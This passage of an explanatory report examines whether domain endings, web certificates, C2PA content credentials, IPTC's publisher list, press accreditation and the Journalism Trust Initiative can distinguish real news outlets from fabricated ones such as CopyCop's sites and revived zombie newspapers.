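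A newspaper that owns a trademark can also claim a look-alike domain itself through ICANN's dispute procedure. Fees start at about $1,500, and a case usually takes around two months. This can recover the address, but the false story on the imitation Daily Express spread within days.

### Open endings and vetted ones

Anyone can buy a domain name ending in .news, though the ending sounds official. Four of the six American-themed CopyCop sites that carried a planted story or were mentioned on social media used it: fldaily, silvercity, usatimes and wval. Truefact used it too.

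Some domain endings have eligibility rules. Anyone registering a .us name must have a connection to the United States. CopyCop had allstatesnews.us. American citizens qualify wherever they live, including Dougan, who lives in Moscow. The .fr ending is for people and organisations in the EU and a few neighbouring countries, yet CopyCop registered many .fr names. The rule lets the registry cancel a name if it discovers a false declaration, but it did not prevent these registrations.

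The registry for .bank domains, fTLD, checks that each applicant is a real bank before the name goes live, and checks again later. It also bans proxy registrations and sets security requirements. A name can cost hundreds of dollars a year or more. The .bank ending works as an allowlist because every site that uses it has passed the registry's check.

Price matters to phishers who buy domains in bulk. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined what attracts criminals to particular registrars. According to the Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, each dollar off the registration price went with 6.6% more malicious domains, and each dollar of promotional discount with 49% more. These are correlations, and phishers may care more about price than news fabricators do, because phishers often use a name only briefly, while a fake newspaper can spread the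 cost over a year or more.

A high price for vetted domain names would not by itself keep out a network of fake outlets. In the earlier example, an operator with 300 outlets spent $200 and earned $2,000 on each. Paying another $1,000 a year for a vetted name would still leave a profit of $800 per outlet. The honest newsroom in that example gained $40,000 a year from being believed and could afford the fee, but a volunteer site might not be able to. The vetting itself would have to make fake outlets hard to register, for example by requiring a different local person for each one.

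Someone would then have to decide who counts as a news outlet. Regulators license banks, so fTLD can check an existing list, but most democracies, with good reason, don't license newspapers. A trade body could decide, as the European Broadcasting Union does for .radio, but .radio also admits amateurs and companies that sell radio equipment. A loose definition would let in content farms that have a registered company and an editor, while a strict one would exclude new newsrooms or journalism that established publishers dislike.

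Starting such a domain ending is also expensive. ICANN's application fee in the 2026 round was $227,000, not including the cost of staff to do the checks. The first new endings may arrive in 2027. CircleID warns that more open endings will push prices down and attract more abuse.

The greatest risk is to publishers who have to stay anonymous. A newsroom that has fled its country may no longer have a company registration there, and its reporters' relatives may suffer if the reporters are named. The vetting body could check the reporters' identities in private and publish only the outlet's name, but its files would then be valuable to hostile governments and hackers. It could also come under pressure to withdraw an outlet's domain. That would harm the outlet more than losing a good rating, because every link and bookmark that readers had saved would stop working.

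For these reasons, a vetted domain ending makes more sense as an option than as a requirement. But if it were optional, a reader could infer little from its absence. Most large American banks still use .com, so a bank without a .bank address is not suspicious, and for years the same would be true of newspapers. Readers would also have to notice the ending, and browsers have tried a more visible sign of identity without much success.

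### The second "Stripe, Inc"

An ordinary web certificate proves only that its holder controls a domain. Issuers grant these certificates automatically, often for free, and a fake newspaper can get one as easily as a real one. Issuers also sold more expensive extended validation certificates, which required them to check that a company legally existed. Browsers showed the company's name beside the address of sites with these certificates, often in green.

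In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll tested whether that name could be relied on. The payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, but Carroll lawfully formed another "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky for $100 and bought an extended validation certificate in its name for $77. This took less than an hour of his time. Safari then displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of his site's web address, so a visitor could not see that the domain was wrong.

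The certificate was accurate, since Carroll did own a company called Stripe. The issuer, Comodo, later revoked it, although it had checked the facts correctly. Company names are unique only within a state or country, and readers assumed the name referred to the Stripe they knew. Another researcher, James Burton, had formed a British company called "Identity Verified" and got a certificate in that name.

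Apple removed company names from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome and Firefox followed in 2019, moving them to a panel that users have to open. Google's researchers had found that people hardly changed their behaviour when the names disappeared, which suggests that most had never relied on them. Issuers still sell certificates that include these names, but few visitors will see them.

The signal also cost an impostor about as much as it cost an honest company, $177, so it could not distinguish between them. Newspapers are more exposed to this problem than payment companies because so many newspapers share the same few names. Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* (2026) describes a site called the California Courier that uses the name of an established paper and does not disclose its apparent Republican ties. Its owners could presumably form a company with that name somewhere and have an issuer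 confirm it.

### Buying a name's age and standing

An operator who doesn't want to wait for a domain to age can buy an old one. When a registrant stops paying, the registrar usually allows some time to renew, then auctions the name or lets the registry delete it. A buyer at auction normally keeps the original creation date. If the registry deletes the name first, the next registrant gets a new creation date, but other websites may still link to the address, and search engines may have used those links to rank it. In either case, readers who remember the old site may visit the new one.

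The Ashland Daily Tidings came back this way. Kate Knibbs's investigation for WIRED began with The Hairpin, a popular independent blog that had closed. According to Online Journalism Awards, its domain now hosted scores of AI-generated articles, and Knibbs traced it to an entrepreneur in Serbia who also had a former official Vatican site. The Southwest Journal in Minneapolis closed at the end of 2020. By February 2023 a search-marketing company owned its domain, according to Twin Cities Business' *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave*. The new site mixed junk articles with a few of the newspaper's real ones, now under invented bylines.

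A news outlet can be sold while it is still publishing. Philadelphia Weekly was sold to Paradise Media, a digital marketing company, in about 2021. Axios' *Philadelphia Weekly lives on as a "zombie" site* (2023) found it publishing advice about escort services alongside lists of the best local dentists and cheesesteaks. The site still held decades of the paper's journalism, so anyone who judged it by its archive would have seen real reporting.

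*Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* (Binswanger and Comber-Wilen, November 2026) reported on several more sites in the area that may be using AI: the Northeast Times, the Lower Bucks Times, the South Philly Review and centraljersey.com. The Lower Bucks Times, then owned by Donnelly Media, had stopped printing around the end of 2024, according to LevittownNow's *Lower Bucks County Newspaper Is ‘Out Of Print’* (2025). Several newspapers had used the address centraljersey.com, including The Princeton Packet, founded in 1786.

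At least three journalists had author pages on centraljersey.com with stories they had not written and photographs of other people. Steven Bassin, a sports reporter who had left almost four years earlier, found his name on a new story about the footballer Lionel Messi. Ken Downey Jr., who had left almost seven years earlier, said the biography on his page looked accurate but the face was not his. A reader who looked up either man would have found a real local journalist.

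Andrew Martins had not written for the newspapers since 2018, but his byline appeared on a stock market story in July 2026. His name could lend credibility to new stories, even though the site had lost most of the work that earned him that credibility. His page had none of the articles that won him four New Jersey Press Association awards.

Domain records can give some warning of a takeover. Zone files may show that a name vanished and came back, and a registration lookup may show a new registrar or new nameservers. Software could then count a site's age from the last such change instead of its creation date. But honest publishers also change providers and forget to renew, so the software would sometimes treat an old newspaper as a new one.

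If the buyer takes over the whole business, the registration records may not change at all. In August 2020, Metric Media bought the Mount Vernon News, an Ohio print newspaper founded in 1939 and run by one family for eight decades. It paid at least $1 million, far more than the price of an expired domain. It told employees that they would become contractors without benefits, and half of them quit immediately. The paper's address, name and founding date were all genuine, but ProPublica reported in 2024 that it had no local reporters and that 17 of its 40 print editions within a year had carried front-page material against solar power, during a fight over a proposed local solar farm.

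## What do content credentials prove about the outlet that signed?

Content credentials are signed records of where a single file, such as a photograph, came from and what people have done to it since. Unlike a domain record, which describes a website's address, they can stay with the file when someone copies it to another site. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard. It is an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

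Content credentials can expose someone who passes off a picture as the BBC's. They are much less useful for judging an unfamiliar outlet, because the operator of a fabricated outlet can buy the same kind of certificate as a real newsroom and sign with the same software.

### The parts of a credential

The software that makes a credential starts with assertions, which are statements about the file, for example that a camera captured it at a certain time or that an editor cropped it. It then lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, the technical name for a content credential.

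Hashes hold the parts together. A hash is a short number that software computes from a file. Changing a single pixel gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. One assertion contains the hash of the picture, and the claim contains a hash of every assertion:

h = H(picture)

claim = H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ), where one of the assertions contains h

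signature = Sign(private key, claim)

If someone alters the picture, the stored hash h no longer matches it. If she changes h to hide this, the hash of the assertion containing h changes, which changes the claim, so the signature fails. She can't make a new signature in the original signer's name without the private key, but she can delete the whole manifest and sign a new one with her own key.

The checking software reads the certificate to find out whose key made the signature. The certificate uses the same format as website certificates, since C2PA's designers chose established standards where they could (C2PA, 2025). The software then checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a trust list. It may also find a time-stamp from an independent service. The time-stamp proves that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so the signature still counts after the certificate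 expires (Content Authenticity Initiative, *Trust lists*).

C2PA calls a credential "trusted" if its signer can be traced to a known trust list. The label does not mean the signer is honest, and the coalition says it does not judge whether the information in a credential is true.

### Two signatures, one for the tool and one for the publisher

According to Kaptur's *Content Provenance Grows Up* (2026), anyone with a certificate could sign in the early years, and getting onto the interim trust list took little more than emailing the certificate in. C2PA froze that list on January 1, 2026. Now only cameras and software that have passed C2PA's conformance programme can get certificates trusted under the new list. The programme sets rules for how a product protects its keys, builds manifests and decides what to sign automatically.

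The change made the system more secure, but the main signature now identifies the tool, such as a camera or a signing service, rather than the publisher. After version 1.4 of its specification, C2PA also removed several fields that had identified people.

A publisher that wants its name on a picture therefore adds an identity assertion, which follows a specification from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). The assertion contains a second signature, made with the publisher's own key, and hashes of other assertions in the manifest, which prevent anyone from moving the signature to a different picture. Under CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, this signature indicates that the named person or organisation authorised the file or took an active part in producing it.

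Few tools support signed identity assertions yet. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, lists seven commercial signing products for newsrooms and knows of only one, from a company called Trufo, with built-in support (IPTC, 2026).

### From the camera to the reader

Suppose a photographer for a public broadcaster takes a picture of a flooded street. Her camera records the time and its own model, computes the hash and signs. The signature shows that a camera of that kind produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the street was flooded, because the camera would also sign a picture of a printed photo of a flood. An offline camera can't get a time-stamp. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, the next program that handles the file can add one, but that only proves that the picture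 existed by then.

She opens the picture in an editing program, crops it and brightens it. The program checks the camera's manifest, records the result and her edits in a new manifest, and signs it. It keeps the camera's manifest but usually not the original picture, so nobody can later repeat the check against the camera's hash, and they have to trust that the program did it correctly. If she crops the picture in a program that does not support credentials, the old hash no longer matches the picture, and whoever signs next implicitly vouches for the crop.

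The broadcaster's website then makes copies in several sizes for phones and computers. Each copy is a new file with its own hash, so the software has to sign every one. IPTC recommends that publishers delete all earlier manifests and add a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for, plus an identity assertion. This protects sources, because a camera's manifest can contain an exact time and place, and many tools do not yet support the standard's own method of removing such details. But readers can then no longer see the record of the camera or the edits, and have only the broadcaster's signed statement, which is very hard to forge.

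To check the picture, a reader loads it into a validator such as IPTC's Origin Verify. The validator recomputes the hash, checks both signatures and their certificates, and looks for the broadcaster on IPTC's list of news publishers. If everything matches, the broadcaster published this exact picture. Whether the reader should believe there was a flood still depends on how far they trust the broadcaster.

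At an industry meeting in Toronto in April 2026, CBC/Radio-Canada and the European Broadcasting Union showed that the whole chain can work for video, using a Sony camera, Adobe's editing software and a signing tool that CBC had built. Kaptur reports that most newsrooms could not yet do the same. Older programs delete the credentials when they import a file, converting a video to another format breaks the hash, and the networks that deliver pages to readers often drop the manifest.

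### The same checks on an invented newspaper

The owner of the imaginary Mapleton Herald can take the same steps. She forms a company of that name and buys it a certificate, which IPTC says costs between hundreds and low thousands of dollars a year. Then she photographs Mapleton's town hall with a Google Pixel phone that supports credentials, crops the picture in Photoshop, and publishes it through a commercial signing service with the Herald's identity assertion.

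Every statement in the credential is true. The phone took the picture, the crop is the only edit, and the Mapleton Herald published it. But the credential contains no information about the paper's twelve reporters, who don't exist.

She could also lie about using AI. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to the images their AI tools make, but she can delete the manifest and sign a new one that doesn't mention AI. Some generators also add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the image itself that can remain after the manifest is deleted. Detectors may be able to find it, though they sometimes miss real watermarks and report ones that aren't there.

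| Check | Real BBC picture | Imitation BBC site | Invented Mapleton Herald | Honest newsroom in its first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File unchanged since signing | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Approved tool signed it | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Name on the publisher's certificate | BBC | Some other name, or none | Mapleton Herald | Its own name |
| On IPTC's list | Yes | No | Only if IPTC admits it | Only if IPTC admits it |

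The certificate exposes only the imitation BBC site of the four, because its operator claims to be an organisation whose key he does not have. Even then, the reader has to notice the name on the certificate, and the operator might form a company with a similar name elsewhere, as Ian Carroll did with the second "Stripe, Inc". The Mapleton Herald doesn't claim to be anyone else, and its results are the same as the honest newcomer's.

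C2PA largely accepts this in its explainer. It says that when a well-known publisher signs a picture, a reader who knows the publisher can be sure where the picture came from, but that the reader may find no useful information if the signer is unknown, and has to decide what to make of that.

### IPTC's list of news publishers

IPTC's Verified News Publishers List is meant to help with that decision. It opened in September 2024 with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR (IPTC, 2024). IPTC's page now names eight members, those three plus Deutsche Welle, France Télévisions, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ and the news agencies AFP and NTB. More publishers were getting certificates, so the number may be somewhat higher. Six of the eight are public broadcasters and none is a local newspaper. By comparison, CopyCop's operators set up more than 300 sites in nine months of 2025.

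A publisher applies to IPTC for a credential by naming its registered company and answering a questionnaire about the company and its news output. An "authorised officer" must submit the application. This person is either in the organisation's top management or has its authorisation, and must have documents to prove it. Delegates whom IPTC already knows can use a shorter process. If IPTC approves the publisher, it issues a credential that lasts one year.

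The publisher also needs a certificate. Since November 2, 2026, IPTC's policy has named five accepted issuers: DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com and Trufo. The issuer has to confirm that the organisation is registered in a country it covers and that the person requesting the certificate acts on the organisation's behalf. IPTC then compares the name on the certificate with the name it approved. Two organisations on the list can't use the same common name, so a second organisation couldn't be listed under the BBC's. IPTC also rejects certificates that a signing service uses for several customers, because listing one would mark all those customers as verified publishers.

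Small newsrooms may find it hard to get on IPTC's list. Under its admission policy, last updated in December 2024, applications are not generally open. IPTC gives priority partly to publishers whose identity is easy to prove, such as IPTC members, and to those in countries the list does not yet cover. However, the July 2026 guidance invites any news publisher to fill in a form, though IPTC still decides each case.

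IPTC says it verifies that members publish "journalistic news content" but does not judge its quality or truth. The policy lists false details on the application, use of the key by someone else, and a request from the publisher as reasons for revoking a credential, but does not list invented bylines. Brown Brothers Media could have filled in the company details for Space Daily truthfully, despite the site's invented NASA engineer. IPTC might well have rejected the application, and its list of reasons for revocation is not exhaustive. But somebody would have to examine the newsroom, as an auditor of newsroom standards does, to find out whether its reporters exist.

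The list protects its members from impersonation better than it helps readers judge other outlets. A reader who finds France Télévisions' certificate on it can be confident that France Télévisions signed the video. But the Mapleton Herald's absence is almost no evidence that it is fabricated, since nearly every real newspaper is missing too.

### Can a signing name earn a reputation?

Supporters of credentials can reply that a signature can become more informative over time. If the Mapleton Herald signs everything with the same identity, readers and platforms can keep a record of its behaviour. After ten years of accurate reporting, they would have reason to trust the name on the certificate. If the paper then published a hoax, it could not deny publishing it and would lose that trust.

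Whoever took over the Ashland Daily Tidings' expired domain got an address that readers already knew, but would not have got the old company's private key. Software that had stored the old key could have warned returning readers that a different organisation was now publishing. This check would not have helped with the Mount Vernon News, because Metric Media bought the newspaper itself and could have taken over its keys too.

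The reply depends on the operator wanting to keep the name. Let V be the future profit an outlet expects from its reputation, and r the cost of starting again under a new name. An operator who gains B from a planted story will give up the name when

B > V + r.

V is very large for the BBC but close to zero for a CopyCop site that has published reworded news for eight months with hardly any readers. For that site, r is the price of a domain, a company registration and a certificate. A state-backed campaign can easily afford about a thousand dollars for a story that gets several million views, as the one about the German chancellor did. An honest newsroom in its first year also has a V close to zero, so a reader can't use the age of the signature to tell the two apart.

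The reply is stronger against advertising farms. In the earlier example, an operator ran 300 sites, each of which cost $200 and brought in $2,000 a year. If every site needed its own $500 certificate, the profit per site would fall from $1,800 to $1,300. If certificates cost $2,000, each site would lose money. The operator could save money by using one company and one certificate for all the sites, but then they would all show the same owner. Anyone could find the network without having to trace servers and tracking codes, which is how the Tow Center did it.

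None of this affects an operator who doesn't sign. At present he has no reason to, because so few honest outlets do.

### Who uses credentials in 2026

C2PA has more than 400 members besides its steering committee, but joining doesn't require a company to sign anything. IPTC's July 2026 examples of working products include cameras from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony and phones from Google and Samsung. France Télévisions, which signs its daily news broadcasts, is the only news publisher in IPTC's examples.

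The operators of CopyCop's clone of France Télévisions could not have signed a video in the broadcaster's name, but they could post an unsigned one. Most visitors would not notice the missing signature, because browsers don't display credentials unless the user has installed an extension. A fact-checker could notice it if they knew that France Télévisions signs its broadcasts and that the video was supposed to be one. A platform's software could detect it if it had the same information.

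Platforms have been slow to display credentials. In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that its credentials identified it as AI-generated, and posted it to eight social media platforms, according to the text reproduced by AI Incident Database. *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025) reports that only YouTube told viewers, in a notice placed where few would see it. Most of the other platforms removed or ignored the data. This was a single test of one clip, and it tested labels for AI rather than for publishers. But a platform that removes a file's credentials also removes the publisher's name they contain.

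IPTC describes some progress since then. TikTok labels uploads as AI-generated based on their credentials, and YouTube uses credentials to mark videos that came from a camera. LinkedIn puts a small "cr" icon on pictures with valid credentials, and users can click it to see the tool used and the certificate's owner. However, LinkedIn removes the manifest from the picture it displays, so readers can't check the credentials themselves.

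A publisher can guard against deletion of the manifest by keeping a copy in an online database. Software can then find that copy from a watermark or from a fingerprint, a number computed from the picture's general appearance that changes little when someone crops or resizes it. Because fingerprints allow for such changes, they can also match the wrong picture, so IPTC suggests storing a small copy of the original for people to compare. The databases also cost money to run, which matters more to a small newsroom than to the BBC.

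### Signing articles

Fabricated outlets publish mostly text, which content credentials have only recently begun to support. C2PA added plain text documents in version 2.3 of its specification, and IPTC says most of the technical work on text and web pages is now complete. But IPTC's description of how a listed publisher signs its work still covers only "images and video files for now", so a newspaper's articles usually have no credentials even if its photographs do.

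Signing would help a newspaper prove that an altered version of its article was not the original. It would not stop the copying that sustains most AI content farms. A reworded story, like those the revived Tidings took from Ashland.news, has a new hash and nothing that links it to the original. The copier could even add their own valid signature.

Time-stamps on both versions might help settle who published first, but readers would have to find the original to compare them.

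### When the signing tool is at fault

A credential is also only as reliable as the tool that signed it. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera could be made to put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken. The cryptography worked as designed, but the camera should not have signed the picture. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

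Revoking a certificate stops people from using it for new pictures. A time-stamp can show that a camera signed a picture before the revocation, but not whether the picture was one of the false ones. An honest photographer with that model would have lost the benefit of her credentials. IPTC notes that Nikon's cameras used an older version of the standard. Stricter rules for approving products should make such mistakes less common, though testers can still overlook a fault.

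Security researchers disagree with the industry about whether the standard is ready. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which summarises a longer technical study, calls C2PA a promising idea but concludes that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. About ten weeks later, IPTC wrote that recent versions had fixed the problems found in early ones, for example by requiring secure time-stamps. It pointed out that the US standards institute NIST and the intelligence agencies of five countries had reviewed the underlying technology. A general review of the technology doesn't address criticisms of the current specification, so the warning deserves to be taken seriously, though the Mapleton Herald would pass even if the standard were perfect.

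### How readers respond to the labels

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, tested labels on 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Each participant saw previews of six articles, three from a widely trusted outlet, such as BBC News, and three from a less trusted one, such as The Sun. The previews had either no label below the picture, a small logo, a label with the source, date and place, or a full panel that also described the checks and edits. Participants rated their trust in the outlet from 1 to 7.

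| Label | Increase in trust in the outlet (points on a 7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Logo only | 0.13 |
| Source, date and place | 0.29 |
| Full panel | 0.50 |

The full panel raised the average from about 3.9 without a label to about 4.4. The logo alone made no difference in the United States. The less trusted outlets gained slightly more, by about 0.05 points for each step up in detail. The researchers see this as encouraging for outlets that want to earn trust, but it could be just as encouraging for an operator who hasn't earned any.

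The way the researchers made the labels adds to this concern. When they could not find details about a picture, they made some up, and they used the same placeholder text for the edits in every label. That was reasonable in an experiment about design, and they told participants afterwards how the presentation had varied. But panels with partly invented contents still made people trust outlets more. The participants could not check the details, and neither can most readers of a real news site. An operator could get some of the same benefit by drawing a panel on his page without signing anything.

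All six outlets in the experiment were real, and the researchers left out a Norwegian site with a record of spreading misinformation. The results therefore don't show how much a label would help an unknown or invented outlet. A follow-up experiment could test this by including such an outlet with a valid credential in its own name.

Results from other studies are less consistent. Trattner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Feng and others, in which provenance labels on social media helped people recognise manipulated content but also reduced their trust in some credible sources. In the BBC's tests, 83% of participants said that labels increased their trust, and the gain was larger among people who did not use BBC News, but Trattner and colleagues found a stronger effect on how existing readers judged the pictures. Project Reynir (2025), a Norwegian group of newsrooms and researchers,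 is working on the labels' design and has proposed its own version of the icon.

### What the law requires

Laws on provenance mostly concern whether AI made something, not who published it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect, and requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose it. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, though the European Commission later proposed extra months for generators already on the market. IPTC's *Industry News* reports that the European AI Office released a code of practice on June 10, 2026, with guidance on how AI companies should add metadata that marks their output.

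The Act also covers text. Anyone who uses AI to write articles informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception makes sense for a newspaper that uses AI to tidy up a reporter's draft. But an operator could try to use it by naming an editor, and Article 50 sets up no check that the editor exists.

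California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, comes into force in three stages. Since August 2, 2026, large AI companies have had to put a hidden record naming the company and the system in the images, video and audio their systems make, and offer a free tool for detecting it. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard and show users the information it contains about the content's origin, and they may not knowingly remove it. From January 1, 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users include such data.

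The 2027 rule could change the result of The Washington Post's test more than any voluntary promise could. Publishers' identity assertions might also survive more often if platforms stopped deleting manifests. But the law doesn't require a news site to sign, name its owner or prove that it has reporters, and its rules for AI companies don't cover text, so a fabricated outlet with real photographs and machine-written articles could easily comply.

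### When a missing credential counts against an outlet

C2PA says it does not intend to create a "two-tier media ecosystem" in which people trust unsigned files less. IPTC, however, hopes that one day the absence of credentials "will be signal enough" that content might not be trustworthy.

Whether absence is informative depends on who signs. Let q be the share of honest outlets that sign and f the share of fabricated ones. When a reader finds that an outlet doesn't sign, the odds that it is fabricated are multiplied by

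(1 − f) / (1 − q).

Suppose there are 1,000 honest outlets, some of which sign, and 100 fabricated ones that never sign. If 5% of the honest outlets sign, the unsigned group contains 950 honest outlets and 100 fabricated ones. The chance that an unsigned outlet is fabricated rises only from 9.1% to 9.5%. If 90% sign, the unsigned group has 100 of each, and the chance is 50%.

So a missing credential becomes useful evidence only when nearly every honest outlet signs. By then, a reader who avoids unsigned outlets will also avoid the 100 honest ones that still don't sign, which are likely to be the poorest or most endangered. If 90% of the fakes start signing too, the formula gives 1, and a missing credential no longer helps the reader tell honest outlets from fakes.

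C2PA points out that organisations of any size can use its standard royalty-free and that free software exists. A two-person newsroom may be able to afford the certificate, but IPTC says that most of the cost is in fitting signing into the newsroom's systems. A large broadcaster has engineers for this, while a small outlet will probably have to wait until its website software signs content automatically. A content farm using the same software would get the feature at the same time.

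Signing pictures is a problem for endangered journalists who need to hide their identity, and cheaper software can't solve it. Paul Reinitz, a consultant quoted by IPTC, says that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible. He proposes that the photographer prove her identity privately to a news organisation, which then signs the picture in its own name. This can work well for someone who films police violence and sends the video to AFP.

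Verification through IPTC's list doesn't work for a newsroom in danger. To be listed, a newsroom in exile would normally need a company registered in a country its certificate issuer accepts, and an officer willing to give a name and documents. It could ask a larger publisher to sign for it, but the signature would then carry that publisher's name, and the publisher would gain the reputation from the exiles' work.

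## Can press accreditation separate real outlets from invented ones?

Accreditation means that a government, parliament, press council or auditor recognizes a journalist or outlet as press. The accrediting body may first ask for payslips, published work or company accounts, which provide evidence that a signed photograph cannot. But most accreditation began as a way to decide who could enter a building or pass a police line, and many schemes examine only the person who applies. These schemes can accredit a real reporter who works for a fabricated outlet, while checking only the company can miss reporters it has invented.

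### Press cards and event passes

In France, a commission of journalists and employers issues the national press card to people whose main, regular and paid occupation is journalism. Holders have to renew it every year. Applicants supply evidence of what they earned and who paid them, so an operator who wanted a card for an invented reporter would also have to fabricate pay records. But the commission vouches only for the holder, not for the rest of the newsroom. Jean-Marc Manach found French sites where half the listed journalists did not exist, and the other half could all have held genuine cards.

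Britain has no state press card. Employers, unions and professional associations that belong to the UK Press Card Authority issue a common one, which police forces recognise. In Germany anyone may print a card with the word *Presseausweis* (press card) on it. So many organisations did this that the German Press Council and the state interior ministers agreed on a standard version, in use since 2018. Only approved associations can issue it, and only to full-time journalists. Some websites sell official-looking cards to anyone.

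To check a press card shown on a staff page, a reader would have to know which issuers are strict and then ask the issuer about that person. Very few people will do this, so press cards are more useful to police officers than to readers.

An event pass is even weaker evidence. Organisers often ask for a letter from an editor and a few recent articles, which the owner of the South Florida Standard could have produced in an afternoon. They also want coverage, so they have little reason to be strict. The Democratic Party gave credentials for its 2024 convention to more than 200 online content creators, so a pass to such an event is no evidence that the holder works for a newsroom.

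### The press galleries of the US Congress

Congress has separate press galleries for daily news, periodicals, broadcasters and photographers. Members of the daily gallery elect five journalists, the Standing Committee of Correspondents, to decide who may join. The committee, which works under the authority of the Speaker of the House and the Senate's rules committee, examines both the reporter and the outlet.

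The reporter must be a full-time, paid correspondent who lives in the Washington area and needs to be at the Capitol in person. She may not lobby or do paid publicity work. If she works for a news site, its main business must be publishing original news every day, and it must have done so continuously for 18 months. It must also be editorially independent of any organisation that lobbies the federal government.

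CopyCop could meet the 18-month rule by waiting, which costs almost nothing, though sites that only reword other people's articles should fail the requirement for original news. A paid correspondent in Washington costs more, but a company with 300 sites could hire one person and mention the accreditation on all of them.

Washington's best-known sham reporter, James Guckert, passed the White House's check but failed the one in Congress. From 2003 to early 2005, he attended White House briefings as "Jeff Gannon" of Talon News, whose owner, a Republican activist, also ran the political website GOPUSA. Guckert gave the White House his real name for the security check and received passes one day at a time. The congressional gallery's committee rejected his application in 2004 because he could not show that Talon was independent of GOPUSA.

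The security check correctly identified Guckert, and only the check on his outlet found the problem. The White House kept giving him passes even after the committee refused him. Bloggers exposed him in February 2005, after he asked President George W. Bush a question that mocked Democratic senators.

The committee's rules also exclude real outlets. In 2014 it refused to accredit SCOTUSblog, a respected site about the Supreme Court, because the publisher was a lawyer who argued cases before the court. In the 1940s it admitted only reporters for daily newspapers, which kept out nearly all Black journalists, since most Black newspapers were weeklies. In 1947 the senators on the Senate's rules committee overruled the journalists on the accrediting committee and admitted Louis Lautier, who reported for a group of Black newspapers.

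Accreditation can also outlast the organisation that earned it. In 2020 EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, exposed an operation that promoted Indian interests through more than 750 fake media outlets. The operators had also taken over the names of at least ten organisations accredited to the UN Human Rights Council. One of these, the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, had been inactive since the late 1970s. Nobody had cancelled its accreditation, so people using its name could speak at the council, and the fake outlets could report what they said. Someone revived the Ashland Daily Tidings in a similar way, by taking over its web address.

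### Press councils

A press council examines outlets, and its members agree to follow a code of conduct, answer complaints and publish corrections when the council finds against them. Britain has two press councils. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) covers most national newspapers and many local ones. Impress, whose members are mostly small and independent publishers, has official recognition under a system that Parliament and the government created after the phone-hacking scandal. The Guardian and the Financial Times belong to neither and handle complaints themselves, so a British newspaper's absence from both lists is not suspicious.

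To join a press regulator such as IPSO, a publisher needs a legal identity and someone who answers for what it prints, and it takes on a continuing obligation. The penalty for bad conduct is usually small, though. IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million, but it never did so in its first ten years. Having to print a correction will do little to deter an operator who expects to abandon the title.

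Councils also rely heavily on complaints, mostly from people a story has harmed or annoyed. A site that rewords harmless local news under invented bylines may go for years without a complaint. But readers can easily check a claim of membership, because both councils publish lists of their members.

### The Journalism Trust Initiative

The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) goes further than a press council because an outside auditor can inspect how an outlet works. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group in Paris, started the project. About 130 experts from the media, regulators and technology platforms wrote its standard, which the European Committee for Standardisation published in December 2019 as a workshop agreement. The participants in a workshop approve such an agreement, which requires less formal consultation than a full European standard.

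An outlet first reads the standard's 130 criteria, which cover matters such as ownership, income, editorial independence and corrections, and then assesses itself against them. It can publish its answers as a transparency report and then pay an audit firm to check them. The scheme assesses how the newsroom works rather than whether individual articles are true. It is voluntary, whereas a commercial rating company can rate an outlet that never asked for it.

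The Journalism Trust Initiative's *FAQ* estimates that the questionnaire takes a couple of hours, or several days to a few weeks if the outlet properly reviews all its policies and evidence. An outlet can publish its report once it has answered every mandatory question, "regardless of how you answer each of them". The FAQ describes an independent check only at the audit stage. The owner of the imaginary Mapleton Herald could therefore describe the working practices of twelve nonexistent reporters in an afternoon and publish the report. The report would give an investigator specific claims to test, but most readers would not test them.

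The audit is the part that could expose her. The outlet chooses and pays the audit firm, so the firm has some reason to be lenient, as auditors of company accounts do. But the firm must itself be certified under an international standard for such bodies, and it presumably doesn't want to lose that certification. The outlet's certificate lasts two years, with a further check in between. If the outlet changes its published answers, the firm decides whether to inspect it again and may suspend the certificate. This could catch a sale like Space Daily's if the new owner reports it.

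Audit firms quote a price for each outlet. The Journalism Trust Initiative's *Call for applications* lists grants of €1,500 to €5,000 towards an audit, depending on the auditor's quote. If an audit costs €5,000 and the certificate lasts two years, the outlet pays €2,500 a year. The small newsroom in the earlier example could afford that, but a volunteer site probably could not, and either would also have to find the staff time.

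The fee alone would not keep out a network, because the JTI's glossary allows one media outlet to publish under several brand names. If an auditor accepted 300 titles as a single outlet, a €5,000 audit would cost the operator about €8 per title a year. To prevent this, the auditor would have to ask who reports for each title, which would also make the audit more expensive for an honest newspaper group.

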